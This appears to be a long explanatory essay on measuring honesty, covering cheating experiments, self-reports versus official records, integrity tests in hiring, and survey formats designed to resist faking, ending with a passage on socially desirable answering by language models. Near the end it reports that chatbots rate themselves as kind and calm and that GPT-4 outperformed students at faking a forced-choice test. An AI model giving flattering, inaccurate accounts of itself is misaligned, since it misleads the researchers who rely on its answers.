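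About 38% of people who score one standard deviation below average are prepared to cheat, compared with about 15% of people who score one standard deviation above. This is a large difference between groups but a poor basis for judging an individual. An employer who treated 100 of the low scorers as cheats would be wrong about 62 of them. Even at two standard deviations below average, a level that only about one person in 44 falls to, the probability of being prepared to cheat is just 54%. For 92% of the participants, the best guess was that they would report honestly.

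The link between questionnaire answers and cheating was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the cheating task. This suggests that the link doesn't arise just because people who have just described themselves as honest feel obliged to act that way. A few items come close to asking about cheating, such as one about stealing a million dollars with no chance of getting caught, so Heck and colleagues looked at the four parts of the trait separately. Greed Avoidance and Modesty, which don't mention fraud, predicted cheating about as well as Sincerity and Fairness did. This comparison is rough because each part had only two or three items, but it suggests that the scale's link to cheating doesn't depend only on items that ask about dishonest behaviour.

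The researchers also expected anxious people with low honesty scores to hold back for fear of the consequences. They found no sign of this, which fits the idea that participants trusted that the task was private.

### Lies that help others, and people who are sure of themselves

Honesty-Humility combines truthfulness with fairness and a lack of greed, and these can conflict. Someone who would never lie for €5 might lie to get €5 for a sick child. In a 2017 study by Klein and colleagues, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and lying was −0.35 when the liar kept the money and only −0.16 when another participant received it. In other studies, high scorers lied to repay someone's trust or gave kinder feedback on an essay when its writer would read it.

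Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others?*, tested whether the link fades as the reason for lying becomes more admirable. In Germany, 775 people tossed a coin twice, and a "yes" sent €5 to themselves, to another participant or to a children's charity. In Britain, 737 people thought of a number from 1 to 8 and then said whether it matched a random number on the screen. A match paid £4 to themselves, to someone with an average income or to someone below the poverty line. The odds ratios for one standard deviation of Honesty-Humility were:

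| Who receives the money | German study | British study |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Someone not in need | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| A charity or a poor person | 0.92 | 0.59 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no link. The link nearly vanished for the charity in the German study, but the differences between conditions there could easily have been due to chance. The British study, which was preregistered and compared individuals with one another, found no weakening of the link. High scorers mostly refused to lie even for someone poor, while low scorers lied fairly often even when they gained nothing. The earlier exceptions may depend on details such as whether a particular person's trust or feelings are at stake. The limit that researchers expected has not appeared for anonymous gifts of a few pounds.

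Another limit, how well people know themselves, has better support. In *Certainty improves the predictive validity of Honesty-Humility and Dark Triad traits*, Santos, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025) asked people how certain they were of their answers to questionnaires on Honesty-Humility or the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The answers predicted cheating better among people who were more certain. In a third study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to feel certain or doubtful about their answers and found the same pattern, so certainty itself seems to matter. Asking about certainty could help researchers decide how much weight to give a self-description, but it would be less useful to employers, since applicants who fake their answers can also claim to be sure of them.

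### When ability tests did better than self-descriptions

Ruffle and Tobol (2016), however, found in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* that scores on ability tests predicted who would report a die roll honestly, but people's own statements about their honesty did not.

The participants were 427 Israeli soldiers in their first year of service. Each soldier rolled a die in private and told a coordinator the result. Every point earned half an hour's early release on Thursday. The researchers obtained each soldier's army entrance score, on a scale from 41 to 56, without the soldier's knowledge. Soldiers who scored 52 or more, the threshold for officer training, reported an average roll of 3.5, the expected average for a fair die, while those who scored below 52 reported an average of 4.21.

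The army score is based on ability tests and school records, but the exams also include questions meant to check honesty, and male recruits have an interview in which the interviewer looks for signs of lying. To find out which part of the score mattered, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 people who had finished their military service. This time each point was worth 10 shekels, about $2.60. Participants also took a 12-question test of reasoning with visual patterns and a three-question test of whether they could resist tempting wrong answers.

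Higher scores on both tests predicted lower reported rolls. On the pattern test, 47.5% of people with nine or fewer right answers claimed to have rolled a six, compared with about 11% of those with 11 or 12. Neither the questions about honesty nor the consistency of people's answers to two versions of the same question predicted the reports. Eighteen per cent of participants plainly contradicted themselves, and more than half of the contradictions came from people who chose "I always tell the truth" in one place and "sometimes" in another.

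Ruffle and Tobol suggest that able people think further ahead. The money is obvious, while the drawbacks of lying, such as having to see oneself as a cheat, take some reflection. They also suggest that able people may recognise the die roll as a test of honesty and behave accordingly. In that case, we would learn less from the experiment about how they behave elsewhere.

The detailed results also suggest that able participants cheated more discreetly. Of the 88 people with 11 or 12 right answers, 43 reported a four or a five. A fair die would produce about 29, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. These participants did take less than the lowest scorers, reporting about 3.7 on average compared with 5.0. But some of them seem to have inflated their rolls while avoiding a six, which would have looked suspicious.

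The failure of the honesty questions conflicts less with the research on Honesty-Humility than it seems to. Ruffle and Tobol asked people in general terms whether they tell the truth, which invites almost everyone to give the same flattering answer. Honesty-Humility items cover flattery, money and status, and people more readily admit to wanting those. A 2015 online experiment by David Hugh-Jones, which Ruffle and Tobol describe, fits this explanation. A general question about whether lying for one's own benefit is justifiable did not predict cheating in a coin toss or a quiz, but questions about specific acts in the past year, such as dodging a fare or inventing something on a job application, predicted both. The honesty questions may also have failed because a sample of 156 people with one die roll each could miss a real but modest link.

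### Do intelligent people lie less?

The idea that clever people are more honest is old. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested more than 10,000 American children for cheating, lying and stealing. According to Ruffle and Tobol, Hartshorne and May estimated that intelligence would correlate at between −0.50 and −0.60 with deception across all their tests combined. However, children who struggle at school have more to gain by cheating in schoolwork, which may explain part of the correlation.

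Results since then have been mixed. In a 2013 experiment, Fosgaard and colleagues used the same three-question test as Ruffle and Tobol and found that high scorers were more likely to cheat.

Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive*, got a similar result with a very different task. In their first experiment, 76 Polish adults filled in a questionnaire about their beliefs and the next day went on eight imaginary speed dates while lying in a brain scanner. Each date asked 20 questions, for example about religion, and a smiling or frowning face showed whether the date agreed with the answer. Participants could double their 50-zloty pay by winning over every date, and the instructions presented honesty and adapting their answers as equally acceptable ways to do it. The researchers counted a lie when someone contradicted the previous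 day's questionnaire to please a date who disagreed with them. Across three experiments, intelligent extraverts and people low in agreeableness were the most likely to lie.

Lying on a speed date takes some skill, since the participant must work out what the date believes and keep pretending for 20 questions, whereas anyone can falsely report rolling a six. Intelligence may therefore increase lying only where lying is difficult, because intelligent people can expect to succeed. But the experiments were small, with only 44 people in the second, and lying to please a stranger in a game that permits it is more like politeness than theft.

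Honesty may also depend on who benefits from a lie. In the working paper *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021), people with high scores on a pattern test were honest about a die roll when they would keep the money, but their reluctance to lie disappeared when a charity would receive it. The journal article *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2022), which covers both a die roll and a task in which people just think of a number, reports only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people lie more for a charity.

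Keller and Kiss (2024) gave the same Hungarian primary school pupils a chance to lie for a reward in two school years and found no consistent relation between lying and eight characteristics, including cognitive ability, grades and family status. If a relation found in one year can disappear in the next among the same children, single experiments with a hundred or so adults are weak evidence for either side. Ability probably has no general effect on honesty large enough to matter to an employer. It is therefore less likely that clever applicants deserve their better honesty scores because they cheat less, a possibility the research on faking leaves open.

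### Is dishonesty consistent?

An honesty score is useful only if honesty is a stable trait. For a long time, psychologists took Hartshorne and May's results as evidence that honesty depends mostly on the situation, so that a child who copies answers in class may be honest about money. If that were true in general, there would be little stable honesty for a questionnaire to measure.

Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested this by giving 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. The tasks and the size of the reward varied, and the reward was either money or escape from tedious work. In most comparisons, people who cheated once were very likely to cheat on another occasion. Honesty-Humility was related both to how much people cheated and to how consistently they did it.

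The raw answers in such a study make people look less consistent than they are, because the answers partly depend on luck. Suppose that 30% of people always cheat, 70% never do, and an honest player has a 25% chance of winning. Everyone behaves with perfect consistency, yet people's answers on two occasions would correlate at only about 0.47, because honest players sometimes win and sometimes lose. Thielmann and colleagues developed a statistical model that accounts for this luck.

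Repeating a cheating task also weakens the protection that a single round gives. In the same example, cheaters make up 63% of people who claim a win in one round, 87% of those who claim a win in both of two rounds, and 96% of those who claim a win in all three. A few more rounds would identify the cheaters with near certainty, though a very lucky honest player could still be suspected.

The old and new findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Isabel Thielmann says that earlier research looked at dishonesty across very different situations, whereas her team chose three with the same structure. In each, people could gain by lying and nobody could prove that they had lied. She cautions against generalising too freely from one situation to another. Someone who lies about coin tosses three years running probably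 does so habitually, but that doesn't show whether they also falsify their expenses, where colleagues might notice and the victim is identifiable. The findings on children in the 1920s give reason to doubt that they do.

### What people admit and what the records say

Cheating tasks involve small sums and no punishment. To test self-reports of more serious misconduct, researchers can compare people's answers with official records. The figures below come from studies of this kind collected in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025).

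| Behaviour | Respondents | Actually did it | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 1,571 | 43% | 9% |
| Benefit fraud, asked face to face | 99 | 100% | 25% |
| Benefit fraud, asked by computer | 47 | 100% | 19% |
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 387 | 24% | 2% |
| Cheating when marking one's own test | 66 | 61% | 27% |
| Having a criminal conviction | 219 | 100% | 58% |
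| Cheating in an online die game | 382 | 4% | 4% |

For tax evasion, benefit fraud and two of the three kinds of cheating, self-reports fell more than 50% short of the truth. Self-reports matched the truth in the die game, but partly because two opposite errors happened to cancel out. About 29% of the cheaters denied cheating, and roughly as many honest players wrongly confessed, perhaps through carelessness.

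A denial of tax evasion is almost worthless as evidence. In Uganda, 85% of the firms that evaded tax denied it, and so did 95% of those that paid. Before asking, a researcher should think it 43% likely that a given firm evades tax. A denial should lower that only to about 40%, whereas an admission is much more informative and should raise it to about 69%. The invented interview about bribery at the start showed the same imbalance, but this example is based on real records.

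Questions about what people would do can be just as weak. Bursztyn and colleagues include a study in which 65% of 156 people said they would return money sent to them by mistake, and 32% of them later did. Among those who returned it, 70% had said they would, compared with 63% of those who kept it. The likelihood ratio of the good answer is therefore about 1.1, slightly worse than the 1.2 in the bribery example. Several Honesty-Humility items have this hypothetical form, including the one about refusing a bribe.

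Honesty-Humility scores predict cheating fairly well, yet people conceal a great deal here, partly because an admission could harm them. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives for misreporting: fear of material consequences, concern about other people's opinion, and the wish to think well of oneself. A benefit fraudster who tells an interviewer the truth may fear losing the benefit and being prosecuted, while a student who admits to wanting an expensive car risks very little. A promise of anonymity helps only if people believe it, and they have some reason not to. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together can identify 87% of Americans.

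Heck and colleagues only needed to rank respondents, so it did not matter if everyone exaggerated a little, whereas a survey of tax evasion has to estimate the true level of evasion. But when 85% of offenders give the same answer as innocent people, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

### Integrity tests in hiring

Employers have to rely on answers from applicants who have a lot to gain. Some integrity tests ask openly about attitudes to theft and past stealing. Others ask about traits such as reliability and caution without making their purpose obvious.

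The case for integrity tests rests largely on a 1993 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, which pooled 665 correlations between test scores and later behaviour at work. They estimated that scores correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, which would put the tests among the better hiring methods. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour in general, such as absence and disciplinary problems, better than they predicted theft alone.

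In 2012, Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards and found much lower correlations. Their estimate for job performance was 0.15 overall, 0.27 in studies by the companies that publish the tests and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. For misconduct at work, the overall estimate was 0.32, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when the information came from company records.

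With a correlation of 0.42, an employee in the better half on the test has about a 64% chance of being in the better half on conduct. With a correlation of 0.15, the chance is about 55%, barely above the 50% expected if test scores were unrelated to conduct.

Employers usually see the later conduct only of people they hired, and supervisors' ratings are unreliable, so a raw correlation understates how well a test would work among all applicants. Researchers raise the figure to correct for this, but they disagree about how much. Van Iddekinge's team found that allowing for applicants who were not hired raised their estimate for job performance only from 0.15 to 0.18, though few studies gave the information needed. The two sides also disagree about which studies to trust. Much of the evidence consists of unpublished reports from test publishers, who have an interest in good results but have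 also done most of the research. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt replied the same year, disputing the newer analysis and maintaining that the tests predict both misconduct and performance well.

Researchers had already had a similar argument about personality tests in general. According to Ruffle and Tobol, a 2007 review by Morgeson and colleagues concluded that such tests predict job performance poorly and that employers should look for alternatives. Ones and colleagues published a reply to that review as well.

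The gap between the correlations of 0.42 with surveys and 0.15 with records matters more here than the dispute over corrections. Someone who hides past theft on the test will probably hide later theft in a survey too, so the two answers will match even though both are false. Records avoid that problem but miss most theft, since many thieves are never discovered, and this lowers the correlation. The true correlation for misconduct is unknown but probably lies between the two figures.

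### Which premise fails

When little is at stake, honest and dishonest people do score differently on honesty questionnaires. People who later lied for €5 had, on average, given themselves lower honesty scores than people who did not lie. This contradicts the sceptical argument that the scores will match because dishonest people have a reason to look honest, are willing to misreport and can tell which answers look good.

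People who cheated in the task were willing to misreport, and they can't have had much trouble guessing the attractive answer to an item about stealing a million dollars. But they lacked a reason to look honest. A good score in an anonymous survey brings no reward, and many dishonest people do not seem to care enough about a researcher's opinion to pretend. When an honest answer might bring punishment, as with tax evasion, people have a reason to look honest even in a survey, and most offenders deny what they did.

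Much less is known about applicants, because none of the cheating studies described here used honesty scores from people competing for a job. Research on faking shows that scores rise under pressure but still vary between people. It doesn't show whether dishonest applicants raise their scores more than honest ones do. If everyone's score rose equally, the difference between 38% and 15% would stay the same. The low correlation between integrity tests and company records suggests that some of the difference remains, but even this correlation may overstate the tests' accuracy. An embezzler skilled enough to fake the questionnaire may also be skilled enough to escape detection at work, and would then count as an honest employee whom the test had correctly identified.

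## Question formats that make answers harder to shape

A dishonest respondent can fake an honesty questionnaire if he wants to look good, can tell which answers look good, and is the only source of information about himself. Researchers have designed methods to address each condition. Some reduce the motive to lie by protecting people who tell the truth or threatening to expose people who don't. Others make it harder to tell which answer looks best, or use information other than the respondent's description of himself.

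### Anonymity and the threat of exposure

The easiest way to reduce people's motive to shape their answers is to let them respond without an interviewer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local election in which 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. Promising anonymity reduces the motive further if people believe the promise, but stressing it too much can make the question seem dangerous to answer.

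People usually admit to more when they are anonymous, and researchers have often assumed that this means they are being more honest. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) point out that this doesn't follow, and they reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. One plausible reason is that people take less care over answers they will never have to stand behind. Anonymity also protects liars, because nobody can confront them with a false answer.

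Employers can't make answers anonymous, since they need to know which applicant gave which answers, but they can warn applicants that faking can be detected. *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests* (Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by about 30% on average, and by more when the warnings mentioned the consequences of getting caught. If faking raised scores by half a standard deviation without a warning, a 30% reduction would leave an increase of about 0.35 standard deviations.

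Warnings against faking lead some applicants to try so hard not to look like fakers that their scores become less accurate. Warnings also make scores depend more on cognitive ability. A clever applicant can respond by faking less obviously, marking a 4 where he would have marked a 5. He may also know that the warning is largely a bluff, since lie scales are poor at identifying individual fakers.

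In the original bogus pipeline procedure, researchers connect participants to an impressive-looking machine and persuade them that it can detect their true attitudes, although it can't. Where records exist, survey researchers can avoid deception by truthfully warning respondents that their answers will be checked. When American respondents learned that researchers would check their answers against public voting records, fewer of them falsely claimed to have voted.

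Two dice games in Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better* (2018) show how much the risk of exposure may matter. Both games appeared in the earlier comparisons of admitted and actual cheating. In one, participants won $2 if they rolled a six on an on-screen die, so the researchers could obviously see the result. In the other, they won if they had correctly predicted the roll, and only they knew their prediction. When asked directly, about 70% of the cheaters in the visible game admitted it, compared with 10% in the private one. The comparison is imperfect because far fewer people cheated in the visible game, and those who did may have been unusually willing to admit it.

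The threat of exposing false answers fails once respondents realise that it is empty. Whether someone would accept a bribe can't be checked against any record, and anyone who has read about the bogus pipeline, a fake lie detector, may recognise the machine.

### Letting chance protect the respondent

In 1965, Warner proposed randomised response, a method that protects respondents through chance rather than a promise of confidentiality. In one version, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Have you ever stolen from an employer?" Those who roll a one must say "yes", those who roll a six must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the respondent rolled a one.

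The researcher can still estimate how many people have stolen. If everyone follows the rules,

share saying "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6 × true rate)

Suppose that 180 out of 600 people (30%) say "yes". The die forced about 100 of these answers, so the other 80 came from the 400 people who had to tell the truth, which gives a true rate of 20%. The same calculation in proportions is (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20.

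The noise from the die makes the estimate less precise, so in this example the researcher needs about three times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answers truthfully.

The die also gives less protection than it seems to. If 120 of the 600 people are thieves, 80 of them admit it truthfully and another 20 say "yes" because they rolled a one. That makes 100 thieves among the 180 people who say "yes", or 56%. Among the 420 who say "no", only about 5% are thieves. A clever respondent will see that "no" is the safer answer whatever the die shows. Innocent people have the same incentive, since saying "yes" after rolling a one makes an honest employee look like a probable thief. If everyone who rolled a one refused to say "yes", only the 80 truthful admissions would remain, and the formula would give an impossible theft rate of −5%.

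Many respondents distrust the method. Bursztyn and colleagues report experiments by Coutts and Jann in which more than 79% of people said they understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous.

The crosswise model avoids forced answers. Respondents see a sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and reveal only whether their two answers are the same or different. About one mother in six was born in those months. If 20% of respondents are thieves, "same" should come from one-sixth of the thieves and five-sixths of everyone else, which is 70% of the group. To work backwards from the answers, the researcher uses

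true rate = (share saying "same" + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the chance of a "yes" to the harmless question. With *p* at 1/6 and 70% saying "same", the true rate is again 20%.

In the crosswise model, "same" is the safer answer, because thieves should say "different" five times as often as other people do. Supporters argue that neither answer is obviously self-protective, and it does take some arithmetic to see which one is. Confused respondents may be a bigger problem than calculating ones. People who answer at random say "same" half the time, which the formula turns into a theft rate of 50%. If a fifth of the honest respondents answer at random, the method will therefore count about 10% of honest people as thieves.

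A list experiment hides the sensitive item among harmless ones. In an example from Bursztyn and colleagues, one group sees three items: liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad. Another randomly chosen group sees the same three plus a fourth, having used illicit drugs. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the difference of 0.5 suggests that half the respondents have used drugs.

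Drug users can defeat a list experiment by leaving drug use out of their count. Those to whom all four items apply have a good reason to do so, because answering "four" reveals that they use drugs. Researchers can make this situation less common by choosing harmless items that rarely all apply to the same person. List experiments also need large samples. With 2,000 participants and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 points for a direct question.

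A company can use these techniques to estimate how many of its employees steal, but they don't produce a score for any one person, so they don't help it choose between applicants. Like a promise of anonymity, they also do nothing about self-deception.

### Why more admissions can mean worse answers

Researchers usually judge these techniques by whether they get people to admit to more than direct questions do. Randomised response does well by that standard. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) cites a comprehensive meta-analysis in its favour, and Bursztyn and colleagues report that it raises admissions of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. But admissions also rise if innocent people confess by mistake, and researchers can't tell false admissions from true ones without knowing who did what.

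Höglinger and Jann used dice games to compare question formats. They recruited 6,505 people online, gave them the chance to cheat, and then asked whether they had played honestly. A random group answered directly, and the others answered through the crosswise model or one of two forms of randomised response. The researchers could see exactly who had cheated in one game, but the other was private, so they estimated the number of cheaters by comparing how many players claimed a correct prediction with the one in six expected by chance.

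Neither form of randomised response clearly improved on the direct question in either game. The crosswise model seemed to do much better in the private game. Its estimate of about 15% cheaters was still too low, but it was far closer to the true 25% than the other methods' estimates. The table shows roughly where the 15% came from, per 1,000 players.

| | Direct question | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|
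| Cheaters counted as cheaters (out of 250) | 25 | 70 |
| Honest players counted as cheaters (out of 750) | almost none | 80 |
| Estimated share of cheaters | about 2.5% | 15% |
| Players misclassified | about 225 | 260 |

More cheaters told the truth under the crosswise model, but over half of the people it counted as cheaters were honest. In the visible game, where few people had cheated and most of them admitted it when asked directly, it wrongly counted about 12% of honest players as cheaters and overstated the cheating rate by about 8 percentage points. The similar error rate in both games suggests that a fixed share of people couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion more than carelessness, because people who answered directly did not make the same mistake.

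One form of randomised response gave a negative estimate of the cheating rate among honest players. Some of them must have said "no" when the instructions required a "yes". They had a reason to, because even though the die forces some honest players to say "yes", that answer still makes it more likely that a player cheated.

List experiments may have the same weakness. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two that researchers had checked against each person's actual behaviour, and both were less accurate than direct questions. One was the study of Ugandan firms, where the false positive rate for tax evasion was about 18% with the list and 5% with a direct question. The dice games involve only small sums and one online workforce, so their exact error rates may not apply elsewhere, but they do show that a rise in admissions is weak evidence of a rise in honesty.

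### Choosing between equally attractive statements

On a rating scale, an applicant can claim every virtue at once. The forced-choice format prevents this by making respondents choose which of two or more statements describes them best, as Christie and Geis did in their Mach V scale. For example, an applicant might have to choose between "I return money that isn't mine" and "I finish what I start". If the statements sound equally good, neither choice makes the applicant look better, and it is easiest to pick the true one.

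The obvious way to score such a test is to give a point to the trait whose statement the respondent chooses, but this gives everyone the same total. For example, if a test has 12 pairs covering honesty, diligence and calmness, the three scores always add up to 12.

| Respondent | Honesty | Diligence | Calmness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara, strong on all three traits but least so on honesty | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
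| Vic, weak on all three traits but least so on honesty | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Vic steals, but he is even lazier and more anxious than he is dishonest, so he gets three times Tara's honesty score. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they compare a person's traits with each other, not with other people's. A fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits, because each point added to one trait has to come from another. If three scores with a fixed total vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.5, even if the traits tend to go together.

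Thurstonian scoring, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, deals with this by modelling how people choose. It assumes that each statement has a utility for each respondent, which reflects how well it fits them, and that people tend to choose the statement with the higher utility. In a simplified form:

utility = strength of the statement × trait level

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of A − utility of B) / √2))

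"Strength" is how closely a statement is tied to its trait, and trait levels are in standard deviations from the average. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) describes a fuller version in which respondents also mark how much better one statement fits than the other, and applies it to nine language models.

In the pair about returning money and finishing tasks, suppose the honesty statement has a strength of 2 and the diligence statement a strength of 1. Wen is one standard deviation above average on both traits, so her utilities are 2 and 1. The difference of 1, divided by √2, is 0.71, which gives her a 67% chance of choosing the honesty statement. Yusuf is one standard deviation below average on both traits, so his utilities are −2 and −1, the difference is −1, and his chance is 33%. Choosing the honesty statement is therefore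 some evidence of being like Wen, even though neither of them is more honest than diligent.

One choice reveals little, so the scoring program estimates the trait levels that best explain all of a person's choices together. These levels don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Wen can score high on every trait. *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (Jansen and Schulze, 2023) credits this with making it possible to compare people on forced-choice tests.

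The repair depends on having suitable pairs. If both statements had a strength of 2, Wen and Yusuf would each choose the honesty statement half the time, and their answers wouldn't distinguish them. Pairing the honesty statement with "I leave a lot of jobs unfinished", which has a strength of −1, would work much better, with Wen choosing the honesty statement 89% of the time and Yusuf 11%. But any faker can see which of those two statements to choose.

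In simulations, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020, *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*) found that when all the statements pointed in the same direction, Thurstonian scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits and were not reliable enough in most realistic conditions. In 49 real samples, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026, *It's All Relative*) found that pairs of equally desirable statements tended to make scores more ipsative, and that more ipsative tests resisted faking better but measured the intended traits less well. Thurstonian-type scoring helped, but it fully solved the problem only if some pairs were unequal in desirability. Designers therefore have to accept less resistance to faking if they want scores that compare people properly.

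### How much faking remains

The fairest comparison of rating scales and forced-choice questions comes from tests that measure the same traits in both formats. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of such tests. Faking raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations on rating scales and by 0.41 on forced-choice tests. For traits that were desirable in the setting, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. Forced choice reduced the increase by roughly 40%. Its scores also predicted outcomes better than ratings did when people were faking.

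Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found a much smaller average increase for forced-choice tests, just 0.06, when something was at stake. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, object that more than 120,000 of the participants came from one study in which the supposedly honest group probably believed that their answers counted too. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small even if the test were easy to fake.

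Martínez and Salgado's own results for job applicants appear below, next to the averages they calculated from two earlier meta-analyses of rating scales. Positive figures mean applicants scored higher than people with less at stake.

| Trait | Rating scales | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Openness to experience | 0.31 | −0.21 |
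| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced choice resists faking well, but the table can also support a less favourable reading. Conscientiousness, which employers care about most, rose about as much as it did on rating scales. The five forced-choice figures average almost exactly zero, but on a test with a fixed total they would average roughly zero however much people faked, because applicants who choose the conscientious statements lose points on other traits. Most forced-choice tests are at least partly like this, so a low average across traits is poor evidence that applicants are answering truthfully. The estimate for conscientiousness isn't very secure either, since nine samples supplied 93,840 of the 95,104 applicants.

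An applicant can defeat the forced-choice format by working out which trait the employer wants. Returning money and staying calm may sound equally good in general, but the first matters more for a bank cashier and the second for a pilot. Cao and Drasgow found larger score increases for traits relevant to the job. This kind of faking takes some knowledge, and Vidotto and colleagues note that forced choice may make scores depend more on cognitive ability. A chatbot can supply that knowledge, and GPT-4 outperformed students at faking a forced-choice test.

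Honesty may be especially hard to protect from faking with forced-choice questions. An applicant who recognises an honesty test can choose the honest statement in every pair, and it is difficult to write statements about other traits that sound as good to an employer worried about theft. The meta-analysis by Martínez and Salgado covers only the Big Five, so its results don't show how well forced choice would work for Honesty-Humility.

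### Hiding what an item measures

Another way to make faking harder is to use items whose purpose isn't clear. Vidotto and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire on alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and expressing one's emotions. Psychotherapists judged 21 items to be overt, such as "I clearly recognize the emotions I feel", and the other 6 to be covert, such as "My physical sensations confuse me". The researchers then asked 267 students to imagine applying for an attractive job. They told some students that the ideal candidate was emotionally detached, and the others that the ideal candidate was spontaneous.

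Students who were trying to look detached raised their alexithymia scores on both kinds of item, but more on the overt ones. For more than half of them, the gap between the two scores was significantly larger than in the comparison group, so this gap might help identify fakers. However, the comparison group was also told to answer like an ideal candidate, so it is a doubtful standard for sincere answers.

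The researchers chose alexithymia because few people know what it is. Most people know what honesty is, so the purpose of an honesty item is harder to hide. Hiding it may still be possible, since Vidotto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told to look as honest as possible raised their scores on an overt integrity test but not on a covert one. An applicant could defeat a covert test by looking it up beforehand, and the test would become less useful as more people learned how it is scored.

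### Getting the information elsewhere

Asking people who know the respondent removes the respondent's direct control over the answers. Acquaintances' ratings provided some of the best evidence that honesty scores mean something. Several acquaintances are better than one because their individual misjudgements partly cancel out, though any false impression they all share will remain. Applicants can also choose referees who like them or owe them a favour.

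Researchers sometimes ask respondents about other people instead of themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues describe work in which people's reports of how their friends would vote helped predict elections better than their own voting intentions did. Similarly, someone who won't admit to padding expenses may say that most colleagues do it. Such answers can help estimate how common a practice is, but they can't safely measure one person's honesty. An honest official in a corrupt office would report widespread corruption, and a researcher who assumed he was describing himself would wrongly judge him corrupt.

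A situational judgement test describes a problem and asks respondents to choose or rank possible reactions. For example, a cashier finds €20 too much in the till and could report it, keep it in case the till is short tomorrow, or share it with a colleague. Test designers commonly score the answers by comparing them with experts' choices. The detailed situation leaves less room for reinterpretation than a statement like "I am honest at work", and the best answer may be less obvious. But a clever respondent can work out what the experts would recommend without intending to do it. Questions about what people *should* do measure whether they know the rules. When asked what they *would* do, people can lie or sincerely overestimate themselves, like those who said they would return money sent to them by mistake and then kept it.

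Stories can also help correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Bursztyn and colleagues describe anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same imaginary people as well as themselves. Suppose two respondents rate their own honesty as 3 out of 5, but one gives an imaginary person who tells an occasional white lie a 2 and the other gives that person a 4. They evidently have different standards, and a researcher can adjust their scores. The adjustment fails for anyone who judges the imaginary person more strictly than themselves, and respondents can defeat it on purpose by rating that person harshly.

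Overclaiming questionnaires, like the one Müller and Moshagen used, are meant to measure exaggeration. In *The Randomized Overclaiming Method (ROME)*, Schnapp (2023) showed German speakers 40 real English words and 20 invented ones, such as "quirty" and "pulsh". The researcher knows that any claim to know an invented word is false, so doesn't have to assume that more admissions are better. Schnapp tested whether appeals to honesty and a reminder that nobody can know everything would reduce false claims, and found no significant effect.

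A false claim isn't necessarily a lie, though. Someone may mistake "mensible" for "sensible", which would fit Müller and Moshagen's doubts about what such claims measure. People who do want to look good can avoid making false claims if they suspect that some items are fake. In an earlier experiment that Schnapp describes, respondents claimed to know fewer non-existent social services agencies after being warned that some on the list were invented.

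## What desirable answering means in a language model

Chatbots tend to describe themselves as kind, careful and calm on personality questionnaires, although no job or money depends on the result. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of training behind such answers. In pre-training, a program learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The resulting base model can continue any document but often ignores instructions. In post-training, developers adjust the base model, for example with sample replies or people's ratings of its own replies, until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant.

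A questionnaire item reaches the model as text, usually with a request to reply with a number. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the software picks one, often partly at random. A reply of "5" therefore shows that 5 was a likely continuation of that text, but not that the model searched its memory, judged its own character and reported the result, as a person is supposed to do.

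### Which human concepts carry over

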